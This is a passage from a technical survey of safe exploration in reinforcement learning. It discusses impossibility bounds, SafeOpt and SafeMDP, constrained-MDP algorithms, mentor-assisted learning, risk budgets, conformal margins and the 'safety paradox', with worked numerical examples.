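2. The agent's choices depend only on those observations and on its own random numbers. The probability q that it ever tries b is therefore the same in both environments.
3. In environment 2, trying b is a violation, so q can be at most η.
4. In environment 1, the agent therefore finds the best action with probability at most η.

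With η = 0.02, on average at least 98 of every 100 agents never find the best action, however long they train. The proof covers every algorithm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

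The bound is looser if b is only sometimes harmful. If b causes a violation with probability p, the agent may try it with probability up to η/p, which is 20% for p = 0.1 and η = 0.02.

The bound also loosens if η applies to each step instead of the whole run. An agent could then try b with probability 2% at every step, which gives it an 87% chance of trying b within 100 steps. It would probably find the best action in environment 1 and destroy the machine in environment 2.

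If an ambiguity set contains environment 2, a strict enough robust constraint forbids action b. Under such a constraint, the agent can try b only if the set excludes environment 2, and because there are no data on b yet, excluding it requires an assumption. For example, a Wasserstein ball around past prediction errors excludes environment 2 on the assumption that errors on familiar actions are representative of errors on unfamiliar ones. The resulting safety guarantee is only as well supported as the assumptions used to exclude environments from the set.

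### A safe place to start

An agent needs at least one action it can safely take before it has learned anything. Kandel and Moura assume a single safe action for the first time step, after which their predictive controller relies on its learned model. In their driving test, that action is to neither accelerate nor steer, which is safe for a fifth of a second in a slow car but might not be for a minute.

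*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) assumes a "seed" set that contains at least one safe setting. One application is choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted in patients with spinal cord injuries. The model has no changing state, so a pattern that is safe once is always safe, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely. When the state changes, the agent needs a safe policy for the same protection, such as the backup policy that many safety filters use.

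### Inferring safety nearby

To go beyond its starting point, the agent must judge an action's safety before trying it. This requires some regularity, such as a limit on how quickly safety can change between similar actions.

A setting x is safe if its safety margin f(x) is zero or more. Suppose f changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the margin at one setting is 0.4 and K is 2, it takes a distance of at least 0.2 to use up the margin, so every setting within 0.2 of it is safe.

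The inference depends on K, the assumed maximum slope. If the true maximum slope is 3, the margin at a distance of 0.2 could be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is unsafe. A designer who sets K to 4 avoids this error but can infer safety only within a distance of 0.1. Data from safe settings may show that K is too small but cannot show that it is large enough, because the steepest slope may be somewhere the agent has not been.

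Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, applies this rule repeatedly. It models f with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, including untried ones. From these, SafeOpt calculates a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the safety margin. It then repeats four steps:

1. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) ≥ K × (distance from x to x′).
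2. It lists the *expanders*, which are safe settings where a good result could prove a new setting safe. To find them, it applies the same rule with u(x) in place of ℓ(x).
3. It lists the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best.
4. It tests the setting with the widest bounds from either list and updates the model.

Suppose the seed is at 0 with a margin of 0.4, K is 2, and measurements are exact. SafeOpt can then infer that settings up to 0.2 are safe. If it then measures a margin of 0.5 at 0.2, the safe set grows to 0.45. A margin of 0.2 at 0.45 extends it to 0.55. If the margin at 0.55 is zero, expansion stops.

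SafeOpt will never reach a setting at 1.0, even if it is much better, when an unsafe stretch lies between it and the starting point. Sui and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm with the best setting it could safely reach, not the best overall. SafeOpt can also fail to cross a safe stretch if the safety margins there are too small. If it learns margins only to within 0.05, it cannot expand from a setting whose true margin is 0.03.

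The SafeOpt theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tests during a run is safe and, after enough tests, it finds one whose value is within ε of the best reachable value. The number of tests the theorem requires grows with the number of reachable settings and, as ε shrinks, slightly faster than 1/ε².

The guarantee requires very wide bounds. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

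β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of tests, B limits how irregular f can be, and γ measures how much an agent could learn about f from the tests. With δ = 0.05, t = 10 and γ = 1, the bounds extend more than 200 standard deviations each way. With bounds that wide, the agent would need extremely precise measurements to expand its safe set at all.

### Being able to return

A state can be safe in itself but impossible to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration guarantees assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if a machine can break beyond repair. They define safe exploration as keeping the ability to return, and prove that restricting an agent to the full set of policies that guarantee this is NP-hard, so no efficient general method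 is known. Their algorithm considers only some of those policies, so it may explore less well than the best safe policy.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to agents that move between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- Its estimated safety margin is high enough.
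- The agent can reach it from the current safe set.
- The agent can get back from it to that set through safe states.

A test of SafeMDP used a terrain model of Mars, 120 metres by 70, with a simulated rover that moved one metre at a time. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25. The algorithm was not given the height of the ground in advance. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

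SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe action. A version that ignored the return condition soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb, as did random exploration. A fourth version that met both safety conditions but did not look for expanders stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

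For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gave narrower bounds than the theorem's, extending only 1.41 standard deviations from the mean. If the model is correct, the true value falls below the lower bound about 8% of the time. They chose this setting to aim for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. SafeMDP also assumes that the rover always moves exactly as commanded, so the only uncertainty is whether a move is safe.

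*Viability* is a less demanding condition than being able to return. Eisele and colleagues, who train their filter inside a learned model, call a state viable if some policy can keep the agent safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They use a finite T because the random disturbances in their model are unbounded. A rover on a level crater floor may be in a viable state because it can stay there unharmed, but it cannot explore further.

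A short plan may not reveal that viability has been lost, which is why Pfrommer and colleagues make each plan end in a terminal safe set. Kandel and Moura's controller has no such requirement. Their simulated car plans up to 2.4 seconds ahead and can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second. At 5 metres per second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop but covers only 9.1 metres in 2.4 seconds of braking. If a wide wall is 12 metres ahead and the car cannot steer around it, every step of the braking plan is safe even though a crash is inevitable.

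Some theoretical work avoids the problem by changing what counts as success. Plaut and colleagues describe measures that compare an agent's performance only with what is still possible from its current state. By these measures, an agent that has entered Hell performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

### Room to explore

Even with a safe start and a way back, an agent cannot explore if the limits leave only one acceptable course of action. Kandel and Moura's assumptions for their predictive controller include that more than one is available.

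| Assumption | Example | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A feasible path exists for every planning horizon | Some sequence of currents keeps the battery below 3.6 volts | No controller can stay safe |
| One safe first action is known | The car neither accelerates nor steers | The first step is a gamble |
| The tightened limit always leaves some feasible action | The voltage margin is small enough for some current to satisfy it | The controller must cap the margin, and the guarantee may not hold |
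| Feasible paths are not confined to a "tightrope" | A range of currents is safe, not one exact value | The agent cannot safely vary its actions |
| Two paths are feasible, one with exploration noise and one without | The car can follow its planned route or swerve slightly | Exploring breaks a limit |

Formally, the tightrope condition requires the set of feasible paths to have a positive volume. Kandel and Moura note that this does not guarantee the agent can always solve the problem safely. The two-path condition is stronger because both paths must stay feasible for every noise signal that exploration can produce. Kandel and Moura acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify for a given problem, and they exclude systems that switch abruptly between modes, as a walking robot does each time a foot hits the ground.

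Given the other assumptions in this list, requiring only a "single safe action" seems less modest. Kandel and Moura contrast this requirement with methods that need a known backup policy or a safe path for the whole run, but their other assumptions provide much of what those methods need. Their battery experiment violated the third assumption when the computed margin briefly exceeded the voltage limit. The theorem also covers only the current plan. It does not show that a feasible plan will exist at the next step, and Kandel and Moura say that proving this would take more knowledge of the system.

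The battery has a quick way out of danger that a moving car lacks. The battery's internal resistance is 0.01 ohms, so cutting the current from 40 amperes to zero immediately lowers the voltage by 0.4 volts.

Learning can stop when a robot has too little room to explore safely. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide moves along the middle of a corridor 1 metre wide, which leaves 0.2 metres on each side. If its model requires a margin of 0.15 metres and exploration noise can push it 0.1 metres sideways, it needs 0.25 metres on each side, which is more than it has. The robot could explore if the margin fell to 0.1 metres, but it may need to explore to collect the data that would reduce it.

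### Data that reduce the right uncertainty

More data help only if they are informative. Suppose the rise in a battery's voltage is aI + b, where I is the current and a and b are unknown. An agent that always charges at 10 amperes and sees a rise of 0.1 volts cannot tell whether a = 0.01 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 0.1. At 40 amperes, the first pair of values predicts a rise of 0.4 volts and the second predicts 0.1 volts.

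A margin based on past errors can be dangerously small here. Both models fit every observation perfectly, so all recorded errors are zero. As the agent repeats the same current, the sample grows, the ambiguity radius shrinks and the margin approaches zero. The agent may then try 40 amperes with almost no margin, although it has learned nothing about high currents.

Control engineers call sufficiently varied inputs *persistent excitation*. Kandel and Moura's exploration noise is meant to provide this variety, although in their case studies they assume that pursuing the objective already produces enough of it. SafeOpt's tests are more targeted, since its candidates include expanders, which are settings where a measurement might enlarge the safe set. Its bounds also stay wide far from the data, so repeating one test does not make a distant setting look safe.

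### Learning with a bounded total of violations

If the agent can recover from its mistakes, it can start without any known safe policy. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analyse agents that return to the same starting state after every episode. They measure *regret*, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy that meets the cost limits. They also add up the amounts by which the agent's policies exceed those limits.

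One of their algorithms, OptCMDP, builds a set of models that fit the data, much like an ambiguity set. Unlike a robust constraint, which guards against the worst model in the set, OptCMDP assumes the most favourable one and follows the best policy for it. In the opening example, the agent would act as if it were in environment 1 and try action b. If it were actually in environment 2, this would cause a violation, but the agent would learn from it and start the next episode with an intact machine.

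Efroni and colleagues prove that both lost reward and total excess cost grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode halves each time that number quadruples. This is acceptable for limits on quantities such as energy use, where a small excess does little harm, but not for a machine that a single violation would destroy.

Efroni and colleagues prove weaker results for primal-dual methods, which adjust a penalty as they learn. These results bound only the net excess cost, so an episode below the limit can cancel one above it. If a policy's expected cost is 3 above the limit in 500 episodes and 3 below it in another 500, the net excess is zero, but the excess from the unsafe episodes alone is 1,500. OptCMDP's bound applies to the excess from unsafe episodes alone. They left open whether primal-dual methods could achieve such a bound.

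### The cost of a safe baseline

An agent that must meet the limit in every episode needs to know a safe policy from the start. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost c_b is known and below the limit L. The difference L − c_b is the baseline's *slack*.

Their algorithm, DOPE, follows the baseline alone for an initial period. It then chooses a new policy for each episode, using three adjustments:

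- It adds a penalty to the estimated cost of each action in each state. The penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action there.
- It adds a reward bonus for rarely tried actions. Otherwise, the cost penalty would discourage the agent from ever trying them.
- It plans with the most favourable transition model that fits the data, which also encourages exploration.

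Planning with a favourable model could make a dangerous policy look safe. Bura and colleagues prove that the cost penalty is large enough to offset this error. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, DOPE's policies meet the expected-cost limit in every episode.

With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

S H³ √(AT) / (L − c_b)

and the baseline-only period lasts for

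S² A H⁴ / (L − c_b)²

episodes. Slack matters because it determines how much the agent can afford to experiment. Suppose an episode can cost anything from 0 to 10 and the limit on expected cost is 5. An agent that knows nothing about a new policy must assume that it costs 10. It can still use that policy with probability α, and the baseline the rest of the time, as long as (1 − α)c_b + 10α ≤ 5. The table shows the largest α for several baselines, and how the two formulas grow relative to the first row.

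| Baseline's expected cost | Slack | Largest share of untested behaviour | Regret bound | Baseline-only period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 44% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 29% | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 17% | 4 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 9% | 8 | 64 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 2% | 40 | 1,600 |

A baseline that exactly meets the limit leaves no slack, and both formulas become infinite. A small slack also takes more test episodes to establish. If costs range from 0 to 10, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 600 episodes to show with 95% confidence that a policy's expected cost is no more than 0.5 above its observed average. Narrowing that margin to 0.1 requires about 15,000 episodes.

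Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on small simulated problems, including one with three states and one in which a device chose between fast and slow service to keep a media buffer from running empty. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula for the baseline-only period gives about 4,000 episodes for the three-state problem and roughly half a million for the media buffer. DOPE never exceeded the expected-cost limit in either problem, whereas OptCMDP's violations added up to a large total. An earlier method with the same safety guarantee was so cautious that it kept choosing the baseline for long periods. Less cautious baselines, which left less slack below the limit, gave somewhat lower regret, although the formulas alone would suggest the opposite. One likely reason is that such a baseline earns more reward while the agent still relies on it.

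A training run with no violations can still include crashes, because the limit applies to each policy's expected crash rate. Suppose the limit is 2% of episodes and the baseline crashes the machine in 0.5%. By the same calculation, the agent can use untested behaviour in 1.5% of episodes. If that behaviour always causes a crash, 1,000 episodes will contain about 20 crashes, even though every policy met the limit. This is consistent with the two-environment proof, which limits the probability of a violation over the whole run.

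### Asking for help

An agent can get the missing knowledge from a mentor during training instead of having it at the start. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Small risks add up quickly under this measure, since a 99.9% chance of survival in each round gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

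"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent asks for help when it reaches a state unlike those it has seen, and the mentor demonstrates what to do. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can reuse the demonstration in similar states, but less reliably as the states become less alike. This assumption plays the same role as the maximum slope in SafeOpt. The regret measure compares the agent with the mentor from the same starting state, so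 acting as well as possible in Hell does not remove the agent's regret from entering it.

As the run gets longer, the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks questions both approach zero. The agent needs no resets and no prior knowledge of its own, and the number of possible states can be infinite. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for these environments.

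However, progress can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe the state, the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is now the number of steps. Halving the bound on average regret then takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and 1,024 times for n = 4. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. A surgeon supervising a robot might manage this, but nobody can advise a battery charger every second.

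### Starting from a simulator or recorded data

A policy trained in a simulator can serve as a safe baseline if the simulator is accurate enough. Suppose the policy breaks its limit in 0.5% of simulated 200-step episodes. If the simulator and the real machine have at most a 0.01% chance of moving to different next states at each step, they have at most a 2% chance of differing anywhere in an episode. The policy's real violation probability is then at most 2.5%.

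This calculation requires the error bound to hold in every state the policy visits. Engineers can check it by running the policy on the real machine under supervision, but the check provides little information about states the policy never visits. The agent may enter those states as soon as it changes its policy. A simulator therefore helps most with finding a safe start, and the agent still needs some form of regularity to explore beyond it. SPiDR and the sampling-based method of Vignola and colleagues, both described earlier, address this by making the policy allow for errors in the simulator or model.

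Eisele and colleagues start from recorded data instead of a policy. The data can come from any earlier controller, and the agent no longer needs that controller once training begins. In the task where a cart balances a pole, the initial data lay far from the goal, so the region where the learned model is reliable had to expand a long way before the agent could reach the goal. The region grew less markedly for the walking robot, whose state has 17 dimensions to the cart's four.

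## Whether the guarantee holds over a whole training run

A violation probability of 2% can apply to each step of a training run, to each episode, or to the run as a whole. The table shows what each version allows in a run of 250 episodes with 200 steps each, if violations occur independently.

| The 2% limit applies to | Expected episodes with a violation | Chance of at least one violation in the run |
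|---|---|---|
| Each step | 246 | Almost 100% |
| Each episode | 5 | 99.4% |
| The whole run | 0.02 | 2% |

If each of 250 episodes fails with probability 2%, the per-episode limit, the expected number of failures is five whether or not the episodes are independent. The 99.4% chance of at least one failure, however, assumes independence. Suppose a misleading data set makes all 250 episodes fail together with probability 2%, and otherwise none fails. The average is still five failures per run, but 98% of runs have none.

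Most of the methods described so far limit risk over periods shorter than a whole training run. DRS-gatekeeper's guarantee, for example, covers one approval of a switching time. The confidence 1 − δ also has to apply over a specified period. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) limits a robot's collision probability separately at each step but requires the confidence to hold over the entire path.

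### One chance in a million

Suppose an operator will accept at most a 1% chance of any violation in 10,000 episodes. Limiting the chance of a violation in each episode to one in a million meets this target. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

At that level, Cantelli's inequality requires the mean cost to be about 1,000 standard deviations below the limit, compared with 4.8 for a Gaussian. If a charger's peak voltage averages 3.4 volts and the limit is 3.6, Cantelli's inequality allows a standard deviation of at most 0.2 millivolts, which excludes almost any real charger. The Gaussian rule allows 42 millivolts, which is practical, but it assumes that the voltage follows a Gaussian even for events that happen once in a million episodes, and 10,000 episodes are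 too few to confirm that.

Direct testing does not help either, because ruling out a higher violation rate with 95% confidence takes about three million episodes without a violation, 300 times as many as the run contains. With δ = 0.02, a Wasserstein margin would fall below the largest possible error only after about eight trillion perfect predictions.

A chance constraint based on the agent's own data therefore suits harms that an operator can accept several times in a run, such as a brief overvoltage. A catastrophe that must not happen even once needs other protection, such as a fuse that cuts the current or a proven limit on the size of disturbances.

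### How a learner breaks the sampling assumptions

*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution, as does the radius formula given earlier. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) also assumes a light-tailed distribution, in which extreme values quickly become very rare. That assumption is hard to justify for a cost that is usually small but occasionally enormous.

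A learning agent breaks the other assumptions in three ways:

- Its consecutive samples resemble each other. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, fading geometrically with time, 1,000 of them are worth about 26 independent ones for estimating an average. As a rough guide, a radius based on 1,000 samples is then six times too small.
- Its policy changes. Errors recorded while charging at 10 amperes may not describe charging at 40.
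- It decides what to try next, and when to stop checking, in light of earlier results.

DrQ's temporal-difference errors have all three problems, and the value function that produces them keeps changing as well.

Gracia and colleagues avoid the first problem by counting a whole trajectory as one sample. They avoid the second by restricting the system. Their robot has linear dynamics and a fixed feedback rule that steers it back towards its planned path, so its deviation e from the path follows

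e_{t+1} = Ae_t + Gw_t

where w is a random disturbance and A and G are fixed matrices. The plan does not appear in this equation, so data from one plan remain valid for any other. This works only if the disturbance does not depend on what the robot does.

### Checking again and again

An agent that recalculates its margin as data arrive gets a new chance to be wrong each time. For example, a policy that breaks its limit in 2% of episodes passes the earlier test of 149 clean episodes 5% of the time. But if the tester keeps going until 149 clean episodes occur in a row, the policy is certain to pass eventually, after about 965 episodes on average.

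A *time-uniform* confidence bound holds at every sample size simultaneously, so the tester can look after each episode and stop at any point. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use one based on betting. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average cost is below some value m. Each observed cost Y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies the capital by

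1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing Y. If the true average is m or more, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. A capital of 20 is therefore evidence, with 95% confidence, that the average is below m.

Let Y be 1 for an episode with a violation and 0 otherwise, and let m be 0.02. The largest possible bet multiplies the capital by 1/0.98 after a clean episode and reduces it to zero after a violation. The capital reaches 20 after 149 clean episodes, which reproduces the fixed test.

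Tangri and Calliess cap the bet at half that size. A clean episode then adds about 1% to the capital and a violation halves it, so to pass, the gambler needs 296 clean episodes plus about 68 more for each violation. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% had a 22% chance of passing the fixed test. It will eventually pass this one, after roughly 960 episodes on average. A policy with a rate of 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

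*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) derives bounds that hold for every state at every time step with probability at least 1 − δ. These bounds are infinitely wide where the agent has no nearby data.

### A risk budget for the whole run

The union bound can also cover repeated updates. If an agent recalculates its ambiguity set 250 times and gives each calculation an equal share of a total δ of 0.02, the radius grows by only 55%, because it depends on the logarithm of 1/δ. But dividing η by 250 multiplies the margin after perfect predictions by 250.

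*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) applies this kind of sum to policy updates. With q constraints and H updates, the probability that every policy is safe is at least 1 − 2qHδ. For one constraint and δ = 0.02, this bound falls to zero after 25 updates. Keeping the total risk to 5% over 250 updates requires δ = 0.0001, and a smaller δ requires more episodes per update. In simulated tests of their anytime method, Mestres and colleagues measured violations of less than 0.4% during training, while a primal-dual method violated the constraint significantly.

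The total budget α cannot be divided equally among the tests if the length of the run is unknown. Tangri and Calliess give successive tests 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of α, fractions that sum to 1 over an infinite sequence. Their method, Dejavu, trains each candidate policy in a simulator and, like the Seldonian algorithm, tests it on reweighted records from the policy already in operation.

The probability that Dejavu ever deploys an unsafe policy is at most α plus the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. An inaccurate simulator makes candidates less likely to pass but does not weaken this guarantee.

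The shrinking shares remain practical because the number of episodes a test needs again grows only logarithmically as its share shrinks. In the betting example with α = 0.075, the first test needs 324 clean episodes and the hundredth needs 1,164. Dejavu also passes a test's share on to the next test whenever it approves a candidate. It can do this because a correct approval uses none of the error budget, and after a wrong one the run has already failed. During an unbroken series of approvals, each test's share settles at about 65% of α instead of shrinking towards zero.

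But "safe" here means that a policy's *expected* cost is within the limit, so individual episodes can still violate it. If the permitted probability of a violation shrinks with each episode, it soon becomes too small to confirm from the data. For example, a permitted probability of 0.02/(t(t + 1)) in episode t adds up to 2% over an endless run, but by episode 100 it is about two in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take about 1.5 million episodes without a violation, and the agent has completed only 99 by then.

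Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each and a total permitted risk of 10%. Dejavu met its guarantee and earned more reward than the other two safe methods, one of which was an earlier testing method whose policy barely changed. CPO, which trained directly in the environment that stood in for the real world, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the limit. Even 20 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof. The proof assumes independent episodes, fixed dynamics and a known cap on the importance weights.

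### When a new policy changes the data

A pedestrian may step back from a car that accelerates and walk on in front of one that slows down. Data collected under the old driving policy then describe behaviour that the new policy will not meet. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for this effect. They predict the pedestrian's path, run the current policy many times, and find the distance q that covers the prediction error in about 90% of runs. For the next policy they use a safety distance of

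r_new = q + β × (largest change in the car's actions)

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to the car. This is circular, because the new policy depends on r_new. If the policy changes smoothly with the safety distance, they can replace the last term with κ|r_new − r_old| and solve the equation. When q is smaller than the old distance, the solution is

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ)

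In a simulation with quadcopters, the first safety distance was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next distance was 3.82 metres. An agent that relied entirely on its data would have reduced the distance immediately to 1.31 metres.

In the simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with no allowance for the policy change, the share of pedestrian paths inside the predicted region fell from the 90% target to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy stopped changing much. With the allowance, it stayed at the target. The quadcopters had no collisions under any method, probably because the surrounding aircraft had also learned to avoid collisions.

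The guarantee applies to each round separately and can fail with probability up to δ = 0.05. Over 20 rounds, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure reaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for the rounds together. Each round of the car study also ran the current policy 1,000 times, and 100 of those runs could be unsafe while still meeting the 90% target. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance to controllers based on barrier functions.

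If only the agent's policy changes and the environment does not react, the agent can calculate the shift, because it knows the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to each action. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They cap each action's probability at a multiple of its probability under the safe policy, then rescale the probabilities. For example, if the multiple is 5, an action that the safe policy takes 1% of the time and the new policy would take 60% of the time is capped at 5% before rescaling.

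Prinster and colleagues choose the multiple by starting low and raising it until a reweighted estimate of risk, which includes one imaginary worst-case outcome, exceeds the limit. In a simulation of biological molecule design, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible, while the controlled policies stayed within their chosen limits.

This guarantee holds for finite data, but only on average over the data sets the agent might have collected, and with a small extra term that depends on how much one data point can change the multiple. A method could meet an average limit of 2% by producing a policy with no violations from nine data sets in ten and a policy with a 20% violation rate from the tenth.

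*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to exclude that tenth case. It adds a margin for the largest underestimate of risk across all candidate policies, so that in each round the chosen policy exceeds the risk limit with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without bound, so it doesn't formally cover the first rounds. In 500 simulated repetitions each of a cancer-diagnosis task and an investment task, the method met its limits at the intended rate. Every action in these tests had an immediate outcome. Neither study tested tasks such as robot control, where an action also changes the states the robot meets later.

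### Margins that adapt to errors

Adaptive conformal prediction, described earlier, controls the long-run frequency of misses. For a target rate of 2%, the basic rule is

a_{t+1} = a_t + λ(0.02 − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the level that a fraction a_{t+1} of past errors exceeded. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out, the long-run result places no constraint on the distribution of the data. *CAS* (2026) uses the rule for a search agent whose policy keeps changing, and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it in a safety filter.

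The guarantee is loose at first. If a starts at 0.02, the fraction of misses after T steps differs from 2% by at most (0.98 + λ)/(λT). With λ = 0.05, that allows about 40 misses in the first 1,000 steps instead of 20, and all 40 could come when the agent tries something new.

The rule can also make the margin too large or too small. One miss at the start lowers a to −0.029, which makes the margin infinite for the next 29 steps, so the agent needs a fallback. After 480 steps without a miss, a rises to 0.5 and the margin falls to the median past error. Because the rule pushes the miss rate towards 2% from both directions, the margin keeps shrinking until the agent misses. This is acceptable if a miss is only a slightly wrong prediction, but not if it means a crash.

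### Tuned radii and drifting environments

Few designers use the theoretical radius. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) proves a guarantee for its radius but warns that the radius may be too conservative in practice. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists alternatives such as resampling the data or choosing the radius that performs best on held-out data. Gracia and colleagues know of no other planner of this kind that calculates a radius large enough to guarantee coverage, and the rest tune it. Their calculation is practical because they learn several low-dimensional ambiguity sets instead of one high-dimensional set, which needs much less data.

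The radius is hard to tune during training. Tuning it on the real machine involves trying values that are too small, and each one can cause constraint violations. A radius tuned in a simulator or on an old policy's data suits those conditions, but it may not suit the new ones the agent meets as it learns.

Environments also change on their own, as when a battery ages. Suppose the true distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance of up to v with each sample. Older samples are then less relevant, so an agent that uses the latest n needs a radius of about

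r = D √((2/n) ln(1/δ)) + vn/2

More data shrink the first term but enlarge the second. If the drift per sample, v, is a ten-thousandth of the largest possible error, D, and δ = 0.02, then r is smallest at about 920 samples, where it equals 0.14D. With η = 0.02, the margin r/η would then be 7D even if the predictions were perfect. To bring the margin below D, the drift per sample would have to be less than about 0.3 millionths of D. A useful margin over a long run in a changing environment therefore requires a model of how the environment changes, not just more data.

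### The safety paradox

Even in a fixed environment, an agent can get worse at estimating which states are safe as its policy becomes safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the "safety paradox" in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (2026). A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the agent has fewer examples of what leads to one. As its estimates get worse, the policy may become less safe again.

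They analyse a function that scores the danger of a state x:

F(x) = E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.97, a violation 10 steps away gives a score of 0.74, and one 100 steps away gives 0.05. If the agent estimates F by averaging over K trajectories, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safer policy has a larger σ. Its μ is larger too, which makes the last denominator smaller.

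A simple example shows the size of the effect. An agent starts ten paces from a hazard. At each step, the agent moves one pace towards the hazard with probability p, and otherwise one pace away.

| Measure (γ = 0.97, K = 100) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to a violation | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of steps | 2.7 | 34.6 |
| Upper bound on relative error | 1.8% | 520% |
| Actual relative error, approximately | 0.6% | 5% |

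The safer policy's estimate is less accurate, but by much less than the bound suggests. The bound's second term does not shrink as K grows, although the real error does. The theorem about σ also covers only states from which the policy eventually violates the constraint, and it requires both policies to move closer to a violation at least half the time. It is therefore of little use for a policy that is already nearly safe.

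The paradox also concerns relative error, which matters less when some violations are acceptable. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, an estimate from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That is as large as the rate itself, but the estimate is still precise enough to show that the rate is below a 2% limit. The difficulty is greatest for agents that aim for no violations, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

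### A second policy that seeks violations

The remedy is to train a second policy to violate the constraint while staying fairly close to the main policy. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the data. The algorithm combines the data from both policies and uses importance weights to correct for the difference between them. The total number of samples stays the same.

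Yang and colleagues tested this on 14 simulated tasks, with five runs of two million steps for most comparisons. Across all tasks, the method had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms and almost tied for the highest average reward. In PointGoal, where a robot must avoid hazards on the way to a goal, adding the second policy cut the main policy's unsafe steps from 0.61 to 0.09 per episode and slightly reduced reward. In PointPush, the improvement was within the variation between runs.

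The second policy produced about ten times as many violating samples in most tasks. With it, the danger estimate's errors clustered more tightly around zero in the four tasks where Yang and colleagues measured them. Without it, sudden increases in cost continued until late in training. These results support the proposed mechanism better than the loose error bound does.

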